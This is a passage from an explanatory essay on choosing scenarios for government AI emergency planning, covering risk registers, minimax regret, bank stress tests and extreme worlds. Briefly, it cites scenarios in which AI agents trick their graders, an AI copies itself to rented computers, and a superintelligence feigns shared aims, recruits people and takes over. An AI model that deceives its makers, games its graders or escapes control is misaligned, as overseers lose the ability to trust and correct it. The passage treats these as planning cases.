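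The team treats all these figures as illustrations, since it wrote the ratings itself and no government has ever used many of these capabilities. The method identifies what a government might need, but not how to divide a budget or when to act. It is most useful to the department as a format for its own ratings. Officials could rate the five or six capabilities they might pay for, and people from other departments could check the scores.

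### What the British risk register leaves out

Mengesha and colleagues argue that Britain's official method excludes the risks they studied. They say the National Security Risk Assessment, the classified basis for the public National Risk Register, leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or have less than a 1-in-100,000 chance of happening in a year.

An official guide to the assessment, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published as evidence, confirms that such a floor existed but describes a more flexible rule. A risk needed a credible possibility of occurring within two years. In general, this meant either a chance of at least 1 in 100,000 in the next year, or credible evidence that attackers had the intent and ability to carry out an attack and that the country was vulnerable to it. Officials put risks that fell short "under review" so they could reconsider them.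 The guide wrongly gives 1 in 100,000 as 0.00001% instead of 0.001%.

This floor is so low that it would probably not exclude an AI catastrophe, given experts' forecasts. Even the 0.08% chance that the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave for the years to 2030, assuming slow progress, is about 16 times the floor when spread over five years. But estimates of such small chances depend so heavily on the question's wording that the same risk could come out far above or below the floor.

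The other rules are more likely to exclude AI risks. Under the older guide, officials could set a risk aside if they lacked the evidence to assess it, as is often the case for things that have never happened. The guide also included a test of the intent of "potential perpetrators", which would be hard to apply to an AI system that copied itself to rented computers against its developer's wishes.

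Some of this has changed. UK Parliament's *Preparing for Extreme Risks* explains that officials still judged risks over two years when a House of Lords committee examined the system in 2021. According to UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), the period is now five years for accidents and natural hazards but still two for malicious threats, which can change faster. The guide's explanation of the method doesn't mention a minimum likelihood of 1 in 100,000. But officials plan for the worst plausible version of each risk "after excluding highly unlikely extremes", so judgements of plausibility and likelihood still affect what they prepare for.

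The guide lists AI as a chronic risk, meaning a long-term problem, such as climate change, that the government assesses separately from sudden emergencies. In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. The minister, Dan Jarvis, replied that the 2025 edition already referred to AI as a chronic risk, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

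Officials must now show how chronic risks such as AI could make sudden emergencies worse. The government also prepares for consequences that many emergencies share, such as the loss of essential services. These measures would help in some AI crises, but the department should still write its own scenario for an emergency that begins with an AI system, because the national register may not have covered it.

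Parallel Parliament's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023) records a Lords committee member's complaint that the system had "a bias against low-likelihood, high-impact risks". Some minimum likelihood is defensible because officials cannot plan for everything, but a minimum based on likelihood alone ignores the cost of preparing. If a cheap agreement with a regulator would prevent enormous damage, it may be worth making even when the damage is too unlikely to justify hiring one person.

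### Whose decision, and which options

A scenario that matters to one decision may be irrelevant to another. Take-off changes the department's choice, but a council ordering salt for this winter's roads would buy the same amount in all three worlds. Whether a scenario matters also depends on what people value. Sarma and colleagues point out that a government official and a venture capitalist could accept the same forecast and still act differently, because they weigh security and innovation differently. If a treasury official counted the department's spending but not the damage, waiting would look best in every world, so no scenario would seem worth discussing.

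Choosing scenarios by their effect on a decision is hard when many organisations will share the set, as with the one from the Government Office for Science. The Office cannot test its scenarios against decisions it does not know about. It can aim for variety and leave each department to find out which scenarios affect its own plans.

The table also assumes that the department's choice does not affect whether take-off happens. That is reasonable for a body that responds to emergencies. A government that could limit the training of AI systems would need a separate set of probabilities for each option.

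The list of options can also distort the result. Suppose someone adds a total mobilisation that would lose 100 in a slowdown, 80 if progress continues and only 10 in a take-off. Its largest regret is 100, so the department would reject it. But it lowers the best possible loss in a take-off from 40 to 10, which raises the largest regret of modest capacity to 80, while the crash programme's stays at 60. Adding an option that the department would reject has therefore changed its choice to the crash programme.

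Expected losses do not have this defect, because adding an option doesn't change the losses of the others. A planner can also guard against it by showing the original losses beside the regrets and trying more than one rule. If the rules lead to different choices, the director has to decide which mistake would be worse, and should know that the decision depends on that judgment.

### A story for every policy

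Someone who already wants a crash programme can invent a scenario that requires one. Suppose an official describes an attack in which the crash programme would lose only 40 and the other two options would lose 10,000 each. The crash programme would then be the minimax-regret choice, however unlikely the attack. If this attack replaces take-off in the expected-loss calculation, the crash programme has a lower expected loss than modest capacity once the attack's probability reaches about 0.5%. If the official raises the other options' losses to a million each, a probability of 1 in 22,000 is enough.

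Sarma and colleagues see the same danger in the common argument that preparing too little for advanced AI would be worse than preparing too much. Taken to extremes, they write, this argument "can also justify almost any level of precautionary spending". The harm from overreacting is harder to see, because nobody can count the research that never happened or the companies that never started.

The department can answer by asking the official to explain why the attack's probability is at least the break-even value of 0.5%, and why a crash programme would prevent nearly all the damage. The second claim is often the weaker one. If an attack is so powerful that no other plan helps, a larger team may not help much either.

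The department can also ask a critic for a scenario in which the favoured policy does badly. For instance, a crash programme might draw security specialists away from hospitals shortly before an ordinary cyberattack on those hospitals. The department can also set the range of each factor and define failure before it runs any tests, so that nobody adjusts them to get the desired result. People still have to judge what is plausible or probable, but these checks make them judge a specific claim on which the outcome depends.

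### Weights nobody chose

Planners who leave out probabilities may still weight their scenarios without noticing. Mengesha and colleagues cite a set of 15 emergency scenarios that the American government once used to decide which capabilities it needed. Twelve involved terrorism, so capabilities useful against terrorists looked more important than they would have in a more balanced set.

The same thing can happen in their own pilot, as they acknowledge. They count the scenarios in which a capability helps and give each one equal weight, so the result depends on which scenarios are in the set. Each class of threat was meant to supply eight of the 32 scenarios, or 25%. A fourth yes-or-no question about cyberattacks would have doubled that class to 16 scenarios and raised its share to 40%, without making cyberattacks any more likely.

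The department could make this mistake with its three worlds. If it treats them as equally likely, the average losses are 70 for waiting, 34 for modest capacity and 48 for the crash programme. Suppose an official then splits take-off into two stories, one about hostile states and one about AI systems with their own goals, each with the same losses as before. Take-off now makes up half the set, and the averages become 103, 48.3 and 46.3. The crash programme now has the lowest average loss, but only because take-off was counted twice.

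Minimax regret avoids this error, because a second copy of a world does not change any option's largest regret. However, one extreme world can determine the result. Mengesha and colleagues prefer to leave weights out, since adding them would bring back the predictions they want to avoid, and they publish the questions that shaped their set of scenarios so that others can see its bias. The department can also recalculate its results with several sets of weights. If modest capacity wins with take-off at 10%, 20% and 40%, the officials don't have to agree on which figure is right. If the winning option changes between those figures, the probability of take-off is worth debating.

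## Testing a strategy against extreme and implausible worlds

At least some officials believe in each world in the department's loss table. Some planners also test a strategy against worlds that almost nobody believes in, such as one in which AI stops improving tomorrow or takes control from humans within four years. They do this to find out which assumptions the strategy depends on, not because they expect these things to happen.

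Herman Kahn made the best-known case for studying extreme scenarios. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), he listed possible outcomes of a nuclear war in which between 2 million and 160 million Americans died and the economy took between one and a hundred years to recover. Kahn argued that a government's choices could decide which of these outcomes happened, even though most people thought of all of them as the end of the world, so somebody should work out which choices mattered. In *Thinking About the Unthinkable* (1962), he argued that refusing to discuss nuclear war did nothing to prevent it.

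James Dator, who founded a school of futurists in Hawaii, turned the idea into a rule, which the website of the Hawaii Research Center for Futures Studies quotes as "Any useful statement about the futures should appear to be ridiculous." He reasons that new technologies let people behave in ways that conflict with their present values, so what later becomes normal sounds absurd at first. Voros, who defined the classes of the futures cone, explains on the blog The Voroscope (2017) that the "preposterous" class is partly a homage to Dator, and that the older classes didn't capture how vehemently some people refuse to consider certain ideas.

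Most ridiculous ideas about the distant future are useless, even if useful ones usually sound ridiculous. Dator accepts that some deserve the ridicule and expects futurists to make the others believable with evidence. In SOIF's interview *The prediction business*, Dator goes further and says that no scenario is more likely than another, so planners should weigh them all equally. A department that followed this advice would have to give an invasion from space as much attention as a cyberattack.

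### What an implausible world can reveal

A better reason to study implausible worlds is that the people who dismiss them may have made a mistake. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg set out the arithmetic in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). Suppose a team's argument puts the chance of some world at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the argument is wrong, in which case the chance is one in a thousand. The overall chance is 0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.001, or about 11 in a million, and nearly all of it comes from the possible mistake. Before a nuclear test in 1954, American physicists wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not react, and the explosion was about two and a half times as powerful as they had predicted.

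This argument gives the department a reason to distrust very small probability estimates. It doesn't help officials decide which implausible world to study, because it supports raising the estimates for all of them, including worlds that call for opposite plans.

Extreme cases can also differ in kind from moderate ones. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) cites estimates that the chance of the four largest maize-producing regions losing more than a tenth of their output in any year is 7% with 2 °C of warming and 86% with 4 °C. A government might test its food reserves against the milder case and find that they cover one bad year in fourteen, but that result would not show whether the reserves would be enough if nearly every year were bad.

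Sometimes an implausible world is worth studying because other people are relying on it. In *AI National Security Scenarios* (2026), which draws on a March 2025 workshop held by a Canadian think tank and the Canadian government, Cass-Beggs and da Mota describe five scenarios, two of which involve superintelligent AI that people can control. They consider such control "highly unlikely" by 2030, but included it because some companies and policymakers are counting on it. They found serious dangers even in these worlds, such as a small group using the system to rule everyone else, so people who think the technical problem is solvable still have a political problem to deal with.

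Preparing for an extreme scenario can also produce something useful in ordinary times, as RAND's researchers observed about defence planning. In the early 1960s Paul Baran of RAND designed a communications network that could survive a nuclear attack. It split messages into small blocks and sent each by whatever route still worked. The internet moves data in a similar way, which helps it cope with ordinary faults. But the fallout shelters that some American families built in the same years had few other uses.

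Futurists can quickly add extremes to an existing set of scenarios by using wild cards, which are events that seem unlikely but would have very large effects, usually with little warning. John Petersen, who collected dozens of them in *Out of the Blue* (1997), told organisations to ask which wild cards matter most to them, whether they could see them coming, and what they could do about them. A team can add the same wild card to each of its scenarios and compare the results. For example, the company that supplies the response team's own AI software might go bankrupt overnight. In a scenario where AI progress had slowed, officials might manage with an older product, but in a take-off they would face attackers who still had the latest AI.

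### The quarrel over climate catastrophe

Climate researchers have argued about how much attention worst cases deserve. Kemp and colleagues think researchers neglect them. The best estimate is that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air warms the planet by 3 °C, with an 18% chance that the warming exceeds 4.5 °C. Studies have found that reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change cover warming of at least 3 °C less than its likelihood would justify.

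Kemp and colleagues' most useful example for a planner is an emergency measure in which governments cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. This might improve the middle of the range of outcomes but make the worst outcome worse, because temperatures would jump if something interrupted the spraying. A planner who compared only the most likely outcomes could choose this measure without noticing the danger. Kemp and colleagues also suggest a treaty with stronger commitments that take effect when early warning signs appear.

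Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, agreed that researchers should study catastrophes but denied that the subject is neglected. The highest-emissions scenarios, RCP8.5 and its successor, account for about half of all mentions of scenarios in the IPCC's recent reports on impacts, although many experts now consider them implausible. The paper warned that more work of this kind could crowd out research on more likely futures, and that frightening scenarios can lead to terrible policies. Mistaken forecasts of overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s contributed to forced sterilisation and abortion in several countries.

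*Reply to Burgess et al* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes high emissions from catastrophe. A catastrophe could also begin with an unexpectedly strong climate response, severe impacts, fragile societies or people's reactions. Suppose each of these five layers, including emissions, independently has a 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe. The chance that at least one fails is then 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%. This figure depends entirely on the assumed 99%, since 99.9% would give 0.5%. The list of layers is more valuable than the number because it gives researchers five places to look for the start of a catastrophe.

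In reply to the concern about dangerous policies, Kemp and colleagues said that models of "nuclear winter" had helped campaigns for disarmament. The two historical examples suggest that planners should worry more about what people want to do in response to a scenario than about how frightening it is. Forced sterilisation would have been wrong even if the population forecasts had been right.

### "Severe but plausible"

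Bank supervisors regularly have to choose extreme scenarios. In a stress test, they describe a crisis and estimate how much capital (the owners' money that absorbs losses) each bank would lose. *The Scenario Culture* (2019) distinguishes stress testing from ordinary scenario analysis by its focus on extremes. If the crisis is too mild, every bank passes and nobody learns anything, but if it is too extreme, banks may hold back money they could safely have lent.

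The usual standard is that a scenario should be "severe but plausible". *A Severity Function Approach to Scenario Selection* (Mokinski, 2017) defines a severe scenario as one that should hurt the banks if it happens, and a plausible one as having a "non-negligible probability". Supervisors therefore define plausibility by probability, which planners in the Shell tradition try to avoid.

Figueres, Montero Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess the severity of adverse scenarios*, tried to measure both the severity and the plausibility of the scenarios in the European Union's stress tests. One of their scales gives 0 to an average mild downturn and 100 to the worst on record. Another measures how much the random shocks in a statistical model of the economy must be distorted to produce the scenario. A score of 0.5 means no distortion and a score near 1 means a great deal, so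 a scenario can become more severe on this scale only by becoming less plausible. The European scenarios scored 0.81 in 2020, about 0.93 in 2023 and about 0.90 in 2025.

Different measures of severity can give different results for the same scenario. Dallari and Gattini (2026) compared the scenarios with forecasts of how badly the economy might do. In most rounds over the past decade, the forecasts gave growth as low as the scenario's less than a 10% chance. The exceptions were 2021 and 2023, even though the 2023 scenario was the harshest of the recent ones on the distortion scale.

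### Starting from the failure

In a reverse stress test, the supervisor specifies the failure and the bank works out what could cause it. ECB Banking Supervision's *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* describes a test that 110 banks carried out in 2026. Each bank had to find geopolitical events that would cut its main capital ratio by at least three percentage points. The median fall in past European crises was about 2.25 to 2.5 points, so the target was severe but had some basis in experience. The supervisors asked each bank for the scenario most relevant to it, not the most likely one.

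The banks' stories included wars, sanctions, energy shortages and cyberattacks, and about a quarter mentioned a conflict in the Middle East. Some banks needed much larger shocks than others to reach the target. The supervisors warned that a bank needing an implausibly large shock may be unusually safe, or its model may underestimate the effects of a crisis. Many banks also planned to rescue themselves in similar ways. These plans may not work if all the banks try them at once, and a bank that tested only its own plan could easily miss this problem.

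The department can copy the exercise. The director might specify that a million people go without benefits for two weeks and ask several officials to explain separately how it could happen. If one explanation requires a worldwide AI takeover and another requires only a faulty update to the identity checks just before a public holiday, the department should look at the update first. It should also check whether its rescue plan has the same flaw as the banks' plans. It had thought of signing contracts with outside specialists to expand its modest capacity after a warning, but if six other departments have signed with the same firm, the specialists cannot help all of them in the same week.

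A reverse stress test resembles the version of intuitive logics that works backwards from an extreme failure, except that someone outside the team decides how bad the failure has to be, so the team can't stop at one it already knows how to handle.

### The worst case within a fixed distance

In *How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios*, Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues (2009) give the supervisors' standard a mathematical form. They keep scenarios plausible by limiting how unusual they may be. To find a severe one, they then search every scenario within that limit for the one in which the bank loses most. This scenario is useful because it shows the bank which risks to reduce.

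To measure how unusual a scenario is, analysts can use the Mahalanobis distance, which allows for the fact that some things tend to move together. Suppose *x* is a fall in house prices and *y* is a rise in unemployment, each measured in standard deviations from its average. If their correlation is *ρ*, then:

distance² = (*x*² − 2*ρxy* + *y*²) ÷ (1 − *ρ*²)

Suppose the correlation is 0.6. If both shocks equal 2, the squared distance is (4 − 4.8 + 4) ÷ 0.64 = 5, so the distance is about 2.2. If house prices fall by 2 but unemployment also falls by 2, the scenario is (2, −2) and the squared distance is (4 + 4.8 + 4) ÷ 0.64 = 20, so the distance is about 4.5. The shocks are the same size in both scenarios, but the second combination is much rarer. A supervisor who set the limit at 3 would allow only the first.

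Within that limit, the worst case depends on the bank. A bank that loses equally from both shocks would lose most at about (2.7, 2.7). A lender that owns property but gains business when people lose their jobs, as a pawnbroker might, could lose most at about (1.3, −1.3). Both scenarios lie 3 from the average, so they are equally unusual, but each firm needs to test itself against a different one.

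Breuer and colleagues also explain how to treat the factors that a scenario leaves out. If house prices fall by 2 and the planner leaves unemployment at its average, the distance is 2.5. If the planner instead sets unemployment at 1.2, the value the correlation predicts, the distance drops to 2.0. The scenario becomes more plausible when the planner lets the rest of the world respond. Writers of AI scenarios can make the same mistake when they put superhuman AI into 2030 but leave laws and companies as they are today.

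The method takes the averages, the spreads and the correlation from past data. If the correlation were −0.6, the two distances would swap. Even with long records, the answer depends on what analysts assume about rare events. Gavell, Kritzman and Kulasekaran, in *Severe but plausible*, tested the scenarios that America's central bank used during the Covid-19 pandemic. Under the usual assumption that outcomes follow a bell curve, the scenarios were "not even remotely plausible". They became more plausible when the researchers used a distribution based on actual experience.

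Nobody has a comparable record for transformative AI. The department might want to know whether faster AI progress goes with more serious incidents. Incidents could rise if attackers benefit most, or fall if defenders do. No one has lived through a take-off, so the department doesn't even know whether the correlation is positive. It can still set limits on each factor and search for its own worst case within them, but it can't calculate a statistical distance to judge how plausible that case is, because the calculation requires correlations estimated from past data.

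### When one extreme decides the plan

Suppose the department adds a world in which civilisation collapses and every option loses 1,000. This may be the most important world for humanity, but it doesn't change the department's choice. Every option has zero regret there, and although the expected losses rise, the options stay in the same order.

Suppose that waiting and modest capacity each lose 1,000 in the extreme world, while the crash programme loses 500. Each of those two options then has a regret of 500, far more than the crash programme's largest regret of 60 in the original table. Minimax regret therefore selects the crash programme, however improbable the extreme world is, as in the example of the official who invented an attack to justify such a programme.

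The choice between modest capacity and the crash programme depends on how probable the extreme world is. If we exclude that world and give take-off a 10% chance, a slowdown 45% and continued progress 45%, modest capacity loses 14.85 on average and the crash programme 51.25, a difference of 36.4. If the extreme world has probability *q*, the crash programme loses 500 less than modest capacity with probability *q* and an average of 36.4 more otherwise. The two are equal when 500*q* = 36.4(1 − *q*), so the break-even value of *q* is about 7%.

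A colleague could easily invent the opposite extreme. The crash programme might rush to build its defences and give one AI system control of payments, police records and emergency powers, and a criminal group could then seize that system. Suppose the crash programme loses 1,000 in this world and the other options lose 500. The table shows each option's largest regret when the department adds these extremes to its original three worlds.

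| Extreme worlds added | Wait | Modest capacity | Crash programme | Choice by minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 160 | 50 | 60 | Modest capacity |
| Every option loses 1,000 | 160 | 50 | 60 | Modest capacity |
| Crash programme limits the disaster | 500 | 500 | 60 | Crash programme |
| Crash programme causes the disaster | 160 | 50 | 500 | Modest capacity |
| Both of the last two | 500 | 500 | 500 | No choice |

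When both extreme scenarios are included, every option has the same largest regret, so the rule cannot select one. If either official then makes a disaster slightly worse, that official wins the argument. An imagined disaster can always be made worse, so a department that used this rule would let whoever described the worst one decide what it does.

If the department compares expected losses and gives the two extremes equal probabilities, their effects cancel out and modest capacity remains the better choice. The officials therefore need evidence that one disaster is likelier than the other. They may well find some, but a vivid description of a disaster is not evidence that it is likely.

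Extreme scenarios can also damage planners' credibility. When Kahn's *On Thermonuclear War* appeared, a reviewer in *Scientific American* called it "a moral tract on mass murder", and some readers never reached its argument. A minister who receives a paper about the end of humanity may set the whole paper aside, including its page on payment systems. The department could cover the two subjects in separate papers and label the extreme one as a test in its title.

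### Four rules for admitting an extreme

A department can answer most of these objections by being strict about what it admits and what it does with the results:

1. Admit an extreme only if the options lead to different results in it.
2. Ask someone to name a mechanism, step by step, that could bring it about.
3. Look first for cheap measures that would also help in ordinary worlds.
4. Use the extreme to find weaknesses in a plan, and set the budget by other means.

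The second rule would have failed in 1954, because nobody could have named the reaction that the physicists had overlooked. A planner can allow for such surprises by defining an extreme scenario by its effect, as the bank supervisors did. For example, the team might assume that payments stop for two weeks while nobody knows why, and test whether its plan depends on knowing the cause.

To apply the third rule, the department can ask whether it would still buy a measure if the extreme were impossible. Suppose preparing to pay benefits from paper records costs 1. There is a 10% chance of an ordinary computer failure by 2030, in which case the records would save 20. The expected saving of 2 exceeds the cost, so the measure is worth buying even if the extreme is impossible. The crash programme fails this test because it loses 36.4 more than modest capacity in the ordinary worlds.

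The fourth rule is the hardest to follow, because people who have discovered a frightening weakness want money to fix it. The department should fund the repair if it is cheap or if they can justify a probability at or above break-even. Otherwise it should record the weakness and decide what evidence would make it act.

### Applying the rules to a stall and a loss of control

Cass-Beggs and da Mota published a scenario at each extreme of the range. In *AI Stall*, AI in 2030 is only slightly more capable than in 2026. They call this assumption "highly unrealistic" but use it to separate the effects of better AI from the effects of more people using existing AI.

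The scenario explains poorly what would slow AI progress. It refers to "several key obstacles" without naming them, though its source suggests elsewhere that a worldwide cyber disaster might halt progress. *The Plateau*, a scenario by Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) in the Centre for Future Generations' set *Advanced AI*, describes a more specific slowdown. Developers run out of good data, AI agents learn to trick the software that grades them, and investors lose interest. In that scenario progress has levelled off by late 2026, whereas METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving at nearly twice their previous rate. The same causes could still slow progress later, so the department could use them in a scenario that starts from today's level of AI.

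The options differ in a stall, and the officials were wrong to assume in their table that waiting would lose nothing if progress slowed. In *AI Stall*, cheap AI spreads to almost everyone and helps attackers more than defenders, who are slow to adopt it. In one ending of *The Plateau*, freely available AI agents overwhelm local governments with ransomware. Suppose that waiting would lose 9 in a slowdown and modest capacity would lose 6. Modest capacity would then do better than waiting in all three of the original worlds. The official who cannot believe in take-off loses a reason to prefer waiting, because of a scenario she probably finds easier to accept.

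In *Rogue ASI*, an artificial superintelligence (ASI) has goals of its own by 2030. It pretends to share its makers' aims, persuades or pays people to build what it needs, and eventually destroys humanity. Cass-Beggs and da Mota write that once such a system can outthink humanity, it is "most likely too late to stop it". If so, all the department's options do equally badly in the final stage, and the first rule excludes the scenario. But a government that can restrict AI training may be able to prevent the system from being built, so it should keep the scenario.

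The earlier part of the story is more useful to the department. Cass-Beggs and da Mota suggest that governments might try to contain a newly escaped system by shutting down the internet and many data centres, possibly for a long time. They can describe a mechanism for this part, but they allow that the system's final attack may be something no human could imagine. A shutdown would also affect the department's options differently. Its response team relies on online tools, and so would a crash programme ten times the size, unless someone had planned otherwise. The paper records, which the department already has a reason to buy, would help in this world too.

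Cass-Beggs and da Mota go further than the fourth rule allows. They argue that even a 5% chance of human-level or superhuman AI within five years would make it irresponsible for governments not to have plans. They divide policies into "no regrets" actions, which help in most scenarios, and "necessary bets", which matter mainly in one. Because the stakes are so high, they think governments may need to start on both as soon as possible, at costs they call "relatively modest".

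The first step is sound, since writing a plan costs little. The second needs a cost estimate for each measure, because the measures range from emergency "kill switches" to stockpiles and citizen defence brigades. Some of them also conflict. Governments would prepare for a stall by removing regulations that slow the adoption of AI. In the next scenario in the set, AI is much more capable and societies depend on it heavily, so governments would prepare by agreeing on limits to adoption. A government could promote AI in offices and restrict it in power stations, but it would have to divide its effort between the two policies, and the scenarios alone don't show how.
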